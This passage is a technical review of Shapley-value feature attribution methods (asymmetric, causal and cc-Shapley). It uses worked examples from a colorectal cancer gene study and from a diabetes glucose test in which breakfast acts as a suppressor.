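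In the simulation, the full model uses a flexible curve for stage and a straight line for the gene. The gene's influence through stage is curved because the outcome depends on the square of stage. A new model without stage can fit only a straight line to the gene, so it misses this influence, whereas averaging the full model's predictions keeps the curve. According to the published equations, the gene alone explains 41 per cent of the variation in the outcome with the right curve, but only 9 per cent with a straight line.

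This is a good reason not to refit when a model treats features differently, as models for gene data often do. Allowing a flexible curve for every feature would also solve the problem in the simulation, but the researchers say it would make the estimates more variable.

They reject marginal values because a causal order implies that the features depend on one another, and marginal values don't account for that dependence. In their linear examples, marginal shares are the same with or without the order. They state this more generally in the supplement, but it is not true of models with interactions. As in the credit game, an order can change the shares of independent features by moving the credit for their interaction. That would be the order's only effect on marginal values, and the genes would still get no credit for helping to predict stage.

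Causal values would account for the dependence, but the researchers would have to decide whether, for example, age and gene expression share a hidden cause or influence each other. They say that clinical researchers often don't know this, and that the truth may be a mixture of the two.

### What the patient data show

The researchers compared three prediction models and focused their explanations on the best one, a block forest, which is a random forest with separate settings for the gene data and the clinical data. Its C-index was 0.754, and fell only to 0.731 when they retrained it without any gene features.

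The Shapley calculation divides the whole 0.754. Guessing accounts for 0.5, and the features share the other 0.254.

| Feature | No declared order | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| All gene features | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| – Expression | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| – Molecular subtype | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| – Stage predicted from expression | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Actual stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
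| Sex | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Genes already rank above stage when no order is declared, so declaring one doesn't reverse the ranking as it did in the simulation. It does reverse the ranking in a linear model the researchers also tested, where genes rise from 0.075 to 0.143 and stage falls from 0.118 to 0.058. In the third model, genes and stage are almost equal without an order, but with an order genes receive 0.170 and stage receives 0.071.

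The stage predicted from expression accounts for more than half of the genes' gain in the block forest. This feature was built to resemble actual stage, so it gains the most when it has to enter first. The 500 expression values gain only 0.006. The researchers attribute the difference to the forest restricting the influence of this large block more strongly than that of the other two gene features.

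Age loses half of its share, although nobody declared an order between age and any other feature. With three gene players ahead of stage, a given gene player comes before age in three fifths of the orderings instead of half, and age comes before stage in four fifths. A declared order can therefore affect features it doesn't include, as it did with A in the credit game.

These figures are also uncertain. If events were as common among the 169 test patients as in the whole data set, the test set contains about 50 events. A difference of a few hundredths in the C-index could change with another sample.

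To test whether a feature matters, the researchers fitted the test patients' outcomes to their individual shares for all the features, with a separate term for each feature, then checked whether leaving out the tested feature's shares made the fit significantly worse. The genes passed this test clearly with or without the order, and so did stage. Subtype and predicted stage together were significant only with the order, with a p-value of 0.007, compared with 0.10 without it. A second test, which compares patients whose other shares add up to similar totals, gave p-values of 0.014 with the order and 0.50 without it.

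The smaller p-values aren't evidence that the order is right. The order changes only the quantity being tested, not the patients, the model or its predictions. When predicted stage enters before actual stage, its share includes information that was previously credited to actual stage, so a stronger association with the outcome is unsurprising. The tests also treat the trained model as fixed, so the p-values don't reflect uncertainty about how a model trained on other patients would behave.

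### Computing the values

Counting coalitions instead of orderings makes the calculation much smaller. The patient study has seven players, and its rule allows 1,260 orderings but only 72 coalitions. With one gene player, stage and ten other features, there would be about 240 million allowed orderings but only 3,072 coalitions.

The calculation also requires knowing how 500 expression values depend on the other features. The researchers summarise the expression values in ten scores, which capture about half of their variation. When expression is unknown, they draw the ten scores given the known features, then give the model the expression profile of a real patient with similar scores. Using twenty scores instead of ten made no important difference to the results.

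If there are too many coalitions to list, the usual software draws a sample and fits the shares by weighted least squares, a method called KernelSHAP. Its weights are the same for every feature, so it doesn't work for asymmetric values. Van de Wiel and colleagues instead draw a random permitted ordering, cut it at a random point and use the players before the cut as the coalition. This produces some coalitions too often, so they correct for it. In a test with 14 players and 10,000 draws, the sampled weights added up to almost exactly what they should. The test shows that the formula works, but not that it saves time on a large problem, because this one has only 12,288 permitted coalitions.

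Companeetz and colleagues studied which causal graphs allow fast exact calculation of Shapley values. In the simplest graph, one root feature influences all the others, which have no other links. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for this graph, even if the model uses only one feature, so no fast algorithm is believed to exist. Asymmetric values can be much easier because the root always enters first. Once its value is known, the other features are independent, and the rest is an ordinary Shapley calculation. Fast methods exist for this if the model is a decision tree, but not for neural networks in general.

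Their exact algorithm is for tree-shaped graphs, where every feature except the root has exactly one direct cause. Its running time depends on how many sets of features can come before a given feature. They expect few such sets when the chains of causes are short, but the number of branches can matter more. If one root has 20 direct effects, 524,288 sets can come before each effect, compared with only one set before each feature in a single chain of 21 features.

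The colorectal graph isn't of this kind, because age, sex and tumour site are linked to both genes and stage. With only seven players, the researchers could list every coalition anyway. For larger graphs, Companeetz and colleagues prove that sampling permitted orderings gives a good approximation if the sampling is nearly uniform and the estimates of v(S) are accurate. Drawing 30,000 orderings for their medical test network took about 11 seconds. With real patients, estimating v(S) is likely to be harder than sampling, because nobody knows the exact distribution of the patients' features.

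For most analysts, the shapr package is the practical option. Jullum and colleagues write that one of the two older packages is experimental and hasn't been maintained for five years, and that the other offers causal values only for normally distributed features. In shapr, asymmetric conditional values work with every available method for estimating v(S), but causal values work only with methods that draw random values for the missing features. Olsen considers this choice of methods important because many real data sets are far from normally distributed. For large problems, Jullum and colleagues recommend methods based on a normal distribution or a copula where suitable, and otherwise a neural network that learns the distribution.

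In describing asymmetric values, they mention leaving out the forbidden coalitions but not changing the weights. Software that only left out those coalitions and then fitted the shares by KernelSHAP's usual method would give a slightly different result. In the example with G, D and C, the contributions of C would have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 1/3 each. Van de Wiel and his co-authors have published code that builds on shapr and adds the exact weights, their sampling method and the treatment of large groups of genes.

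### What the declared order contributes

The genes' share rises from 0.130 to 0.173 only because the researchers declared that genes come before stage. The data affect the size of the increase, since the genes couldn't get credit for predicting stage if expression carried no information about it. But, as in the credit game, the output can't show whether the declared order is right.

The researchers present a further result as evidence that their method captures how stage mediates the effect of genes on the outcome. They compared the genes' shares among patients at different stages. The shares differed between stages without the order (p = 0.0014), and the difference was much clearer with it (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹).

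This result would be likely even without any mediation. When stage enters before the genes, the expected prediction for a stage II patient is already the stage II average, so the genes' later contributions must average to zero across stage II patients. Orderings with stage first therefore add nothing to the average difference between stages. If the genes are a single player, removing these orderings exactly doubles that difference, whatever the model. With three gene players, the same reasoning applies, but the factor can differ.

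The researchers' formula for two features confirms this. If the model is β1G + β2D and the correlation between G and D is γ, the genes' average share among patients at stage D is γD(β1 + β2γ)/2 without an order and γD(β1 + β2γ) with the genes first. If β2 = 0, the model ignores stage and nothing can pass through stage to the prediction, but putting the genes first still doubles the difference between stages. The clearer result for the patients therefore shows that genes and stage are related, not that one acts through the other.

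The order itself is also open to doubt. The researchers justify it by saying that genomic changes are often thought to be close to the root cause of a disease. That is convincing for an inherited variant such as APOE4, which a person carries from birth, but less so for gene expression, which is a measurement of what cells are doing when the sample is taken.

A common cause could explain the correlation between expression and stage. For example, a tumour that has grown for longer has had more time to spread and more time for its gene activity to change. Expression would then predict stage without influencing it. The causes-first rule would give no reason to put either feature first, so the share calculated without an order, 0.130, would be the appropriate one.

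A tumour can also change measured gene expression as it grows and invades other tissue, because its cells may run short of oxygen and immune cells may move in. Stage would then be the cause and expression the effect, at least for some genes. In the simulation, the genes' share would fall from 0.48 to 0.02 if the analyst reversed the causal order. The fall would probably differ in the patient data, which have three gene players and weaker links.

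Most likely, some of the 500 genes help a tumour to spread and others respond to its spread. A single merged player cannot represent both, because the whole group must enter either before stage or after it. The researchers could split the group and declare an order only for genes with an established causal role. But the remaining genes would be correlated with those genes, so the division of credit would again depend on which genes were players.

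The researchers warn against giving asymmetric values a causal interpretation "without further assumptions", and Goedhart's slides include the disclaimer that no measure of importance is best in general. The share of 0.173 therefore describes how much the genes contribute to the model's accuracy when they get credit for all the information they carry about stage. It doesn't show that changing gene activity would change a patient's stage or chance of relapse.

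The main clinical point, that genes carry some relevant information, doesn't depend on the order. Without the order, the gene features still receive 0.130 of the 0.254 that the model gains over guessing. Part of that could come from counting the gene information as three players, which the researchers could check by merging all three and repeating the calculation.

They call the small drop in accuracy after removing the genes, 0.023 in the C-index, misleading. It is misleading as a measure of how much information genes carry, but it is the right figure for a hospital that already knows each patient's stage and is deciding whether to pay for a gene test. On a second measure, which tests how well the model distinguishes patients who relapse within five years, accuracy falls from 0.789 to 0.737, so the test may be worth more for some purposes than the C-index suggests.

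The researchers could also report the genes' share with stage entering first, using the values of v(S) they have already estimated. Readers could then see how much the genes' share depends on the assumption that gene activity comes before stage.

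## Features that are effects of the outcome: breakfast and a diabetes test

In the colorectal cancer study, genes and tumour stage both come before the relapse they help to predict. In diagnosis, the disease usually comes first and produces the test results that a model uses to detect it. One example is the blood glucose test that Martin and Haufe use to illustrate colliders, in which the patient has eaten breakfast against the doctor's instructions. That breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes, but most versions of the Shapley value give it a share of the prediction.

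### Two patients with the same reading

In the example, blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, on diabetes Y (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not) and on noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Diabetes has a probability of 0.15. The three are independent.

For a patient with C = 100 and G = 130, the glucose reading is inconclusive by itself, because glucose averages 109 in patients without diabetes and 149 in patients with it. After such a large breakfast, however, the averages are 125 and 165. The reading is close to 125 and 3.5 standard deviations of the noise below 165, so this patient almost certainly doesn't have diabetes.

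Martin and Haufe derive the best possible prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(Y = 1 | G, C) ≈ σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109.3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

For this patient it is about 0.0004. With glucose alone the probability is 0.177, and with breakfast alone or no information it is 0.15. The two orderings are:

- C first: C adds 0, and G adds −0.150.
- G first: G adds 0.027, and C adds −0.177.

The ordinary conditional shares are therefore −0.088 for C and −0.061 for G. Asymmetric Shapley values with causes first allow only the ordering with C first, because breakfast influences glucose and not the reverse. They give 0 for C and −0.150 for G.

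A second patient has the same reading but ate little (C = 20). The average reading without diabetes would then be only 93, so the probability of diabetes is 0.994. The table gives the shares of C and G for both patients, using the best possible prediction as the model.

| Version | C = 100: shares of C, G | C = 20: shares of C, G |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.088, −0.061 | 0.408, 0.436 |
| Marginal | −0.227, 0.077 | 0.428, 0.416 |
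| Causal | −0.190, 0.040 | 0.307, 0.537 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0, −0.150 | 0, 0.844 |
| do-Shapley | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Breakfast and diabetes become related once the glucose reading is known. This relation is called *collider bias*, and glucose is the collider. A feature like C, called a *suppressor*, carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it lets the model remove irrelevant variation from a feature that does.

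*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case. One feature is a signal plus a disturbance, x1 = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, have the same size, although x2 contains no signal.

Marginal and causal values give C an even larger negative share for the first patient. When only glucose is known, both methods fill in breakfasts from the whole population, which gives an average prediction of 0.380 instead of 0.177. Glucose then receives a positive share, even though the model predicts a very low probability of diabetes for this patient. Martin and Haufe also found negative causal values for large breakfasts in simulated patients. Do-Shapley values, which credit only causes of the real outcome, are zero for both features because changing either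 one would neither cause nor cure diabetes.

*Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a descendant of a collider can have the same effect. Breakfast would therefore also become useful if glucose were replaced in the model by a risk score calculated from it. According to the paper, one advantage of Shapley values is that they evaluate every combination of features. But some of those combinations contain the collider, and averaging reduces their effect without removing it.

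### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe's solution, *cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context Shapley"), treats the feature under study differently from the features already known, which they call its context. It observes the first and intervenes on the second:

cc-Shapley value of i = Σ over all S without i of [usual Shapley weight] × (E[Y | x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)])

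We can find what breakfast adds in the context of glucose by imagining that a doctor sets the patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion. The reading then gives no information about diabetes, whatever the patient ate, so the probability stays at 0.15. C therefore adds nothing in either context, and its value is zero.

Glucose still adds 0.027 without context. Nothing in the example influences breakfast, so setting it to 100 has the same effect as observing it, and glucose adds −0.150 in that context. The cc-Shapley value of glucose is the average of these two numbers, −0.061, the same as its ordinary conditional share.

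The two values add up to −0.061, but the prediction is 0.150 below the average. The missing −0.088 is the share that C has lost. Martin and Haufe acknowledge in their appendix that cc-Shapley values generally don't satisfy the efficiency axiom. No single v(S) generates the values, because a feature is treated differently when it is under study than when it is context. Martin and Haufe also deliberately give up symmetry.

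The paper's claim that the information in C now counts towards the importance of G is only half true, because G gets credit for that information only in the ordering where C comes first. When G comes first, the correction for breakfast disappears from the explanation.

They prove that a feature receives zero credit if the causal graph contains no path that could make it statistically related to the outcome. Setting context features removes the arrows into them, so it can't open a closed path, whereas observing a collider can.

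A simpler way to protect against suppressors is to measure how well each feature alone predicts the outcome. Martin and Haufe reject this because it misses interactions, but in their example each feature is informative alone, contrary to what they claim. The outcome is the product of two fair coins, each 0 or 1, so seeing a 1 on either coin raises the expected outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. The XOR function, which Raskutti and colleagues use for the same purpose, is a valid example because neither input helps until the other is known. When the two inputs are independent, cc-Shapley credits both, with the same values as an ordinary Shapley calculation.

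### A second glucose column

Giving up efficiency helps with duplicated features. Suppose the laboratory reports glucose in two units, and software calculates the second column from the first. For the patient with C = 100, the values are:

| Version | Breakfast | Glucose | Converted glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.118 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.061 | −0.016 |

In the conditional version, adding a copy of the glucose column reduces glucose's share and shifts credit to breakfast, just as adding a copy shifted credit to A in the credit game. With cc-Shapley, breakfast and the original glucose column keep their values. This holds for any added column that influences neither the outcome nor another feature, because setting it changes nothing else.

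The copy's own value depends on the causal graph. If software had recorded both columns separately from the same measurement, neither would influence the other, and each would receive −0.061. cc-Shapley values avoid dilution only because they no longer divide credit among the features, so a reader can't add up the columns' values to find how much of the prediction glucose accounts for.

### The same chain in two directions

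Asymmetric values also give breakfast zero, and their shares add up. Martin and Haufe base their objection to these values on two small graphs. In the first, X influences a mediator M, which influences the outcome Y. For example, salt intake could affect blood pressure, which affects the risk of stroke. In the second, Y influences M, which influences X. For example, an infection could cause fever, which causes sweating.

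Martin and Haufe use only formulas, so we add a numerical example. Let each variable be 1 or 0 with equal probability, and let neighbours in the chain agree 90 per cent of the time. Both graphs then produce the same distribution of data. If X and M are both 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.5. If we know only that X = 1, the probability is 0.82. The table gives the Shapley values of X and M.

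| Graph | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.32, 0.08 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| Y → M → X | 0.16, 0.24 | 0, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.40 |

Under the causes-first rule, X gets most of the credit in the first graph and none in the second, although it is equally informative in both. Martin and Haufe call this inconsistent. Frye and colleagues could answer that their rule credits whichever feature comes first in the causal order, which is M in the second graph. But they favoured the ancestor because it is more fundamental, and that reason is weaker when both features are symptoms. A doctor who saw zero credit for sweating might wrongly conclude that sweating is unrelated to the infection.

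The cc-Shapley paper notes that the value of X is the same in both graphs, but it doesn't mention that the value of M changes. When the arrows reverse, M's value rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the two values then add up to 0.56, more than the 0.40 they are meant to explain. So cc-Shapley also treats causes and effects of the outcome differently, but the difference appears in the value of the mediator, M.

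The asymmetric value of zero for breakfast also depends on breakfast being a cause of glucose. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe another kind of suppressor, where two features share the same noise but only the first also contains the signal. For example, a second sensor might pick up only the interference affecting the first. Neither feature causes the other, so the causes-first rule allows both orderings. The second feature therefore gets credit under that rule for helping to remove the noise, but its cc-Shapley value is zero.

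### Tests on simulated and real data

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. For each model, they compared three regression coefficients for the first feature: with no other feature known, with the second feature observed, and with the second feature set. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. They show this in a scatter plot and do not report an average error.

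The method didn't need the causal graphs as input, because an algorithm recovered them from the data. That algorithm is designed for linear models with noise that isn't normally distributed, and the researchers had generated data of that kind, so the test gives little evidence about data that doesn't fit those assumptions.

The second test is an artificial diabetes example that replaces breakfast with body mass index (BMI), which raises the risk of diabetes. The other features are blood glucose and average blood sugar, which both depend on BMI and on diabetes. With ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI appeared to lower the risk. This is because a high BMI, like a large breakfast, offers an explanation other than diabetes for a given sugar reading, and contexts with at least one sugar reading carry two thirds of the weight. BMI's cc-Shapley value equals its effect on the prediction when nothing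 else is known. We calculate from the published equations that this is about +0.14 for a BMI of 35, since the probability of diabetes is 0.27 at that BMI and 0.13 on average.

For real data, the researchers used measurements of eight proteins in cells, which Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven, with each level coded as 0, 1 or 2. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC went with slightly higher PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. Many cells with high levels of another protein, P38, also had negative ordinary Shapley values for P38. The paper again presents these results mainly as charts.

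The protein test has no correct answer to compare the results with. The researchers prefer the cc-Shapley values for being closer to what each protein shows alone, even though they had rejected that measure as insufficient. They calculated both kinds of value from 10,000 artificial cells, which they generated from a causal model fitted to the data using a published graph. If the graph is wrong, the cc-Shapley values could be wrong too.

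The method needs the whole causal graph and assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones. It also requires two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, and the researchers didn't test faster approximations.

### Whether breakfast should get zero

Breakfast helps the model. Given one patient with diabetes and one without, the model ranks them correctly 97.7 per cent of the time using glucose alone and 99.8 per cent of the time using glucose and breakfast, which cuts the errors to about a tenth. Giving breakfast zero credit would mislead a clinic that is deciding whether to ask patients what they ate.

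*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that suppressors can significantly reduce prediction error, but argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues think relevance covers several questions and has no single correct definition. On their view, breakfast is causally irrelevant to diabetes, and statistically irrelevant when considered alone, but relevant to predicting diabetes from glucose. Their position seems better, because the clinic's question is as legitimate as a researcher's.

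Breakfast's value of zero also depends on explaining the disease instead of the model. Martin and Haufe say their method can also explain a model's output if the output is added to the causal graph as an effect of all the features. They don't report the result for breakfast, but it follows from the numbers above. With glucose set to 130, the average output is 0.380, and it falls to 0.0004 for a patient with C = 100. The cc-Shapley value of breakfast is then −0.190, the same as its causal Shapley value, so intervening on the context doesn't remove breakfast's credit when the model is being explained.

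The strongest reason to give breakfast zero credit is that people could misread its negative share. A protective drug can have the same negative share as a large breakfast, and they would need causal knowledge to tell the two apart. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that crediting suppressors leads to false discoveries and to advice that can't work. It also notes that feature attributions alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark in an image as a shortcut to the answer or treats it as a nuisance.

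Haufe and colleagues go further and question what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. The diabetes model depends only on G − 0.4C, which equals 85 + 40Y + U and doesn't vary with breakfast. Eating more would raise the patient's glucose, and the model would subtract exactly that increase. However, the second patient could lower the predicted probability from 0.994 to 0.0004 by falsely claiming to have eaten as much as the first.

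This matters for fairness audits, because a protected attribute can be a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts for age. Age then gets a share of the prediction even if the predictions don't differ between age groups.

Deleting such a column can create the disparity that an auditor wants to prevent. For example, two patients without diabetes and with no measurement noise might have C = 100 and C = 20. The full model gives both a probability of diabetes below 0.01 per cent. A model that receives only glucose gives the first patient 7.3 per cent and the second about 0.01 per cent. If C were a protected attribute, the full model would satisfy demographic parity and the glucose-only model would violate it, even though C has a non-zero marginal share only in the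 full model.
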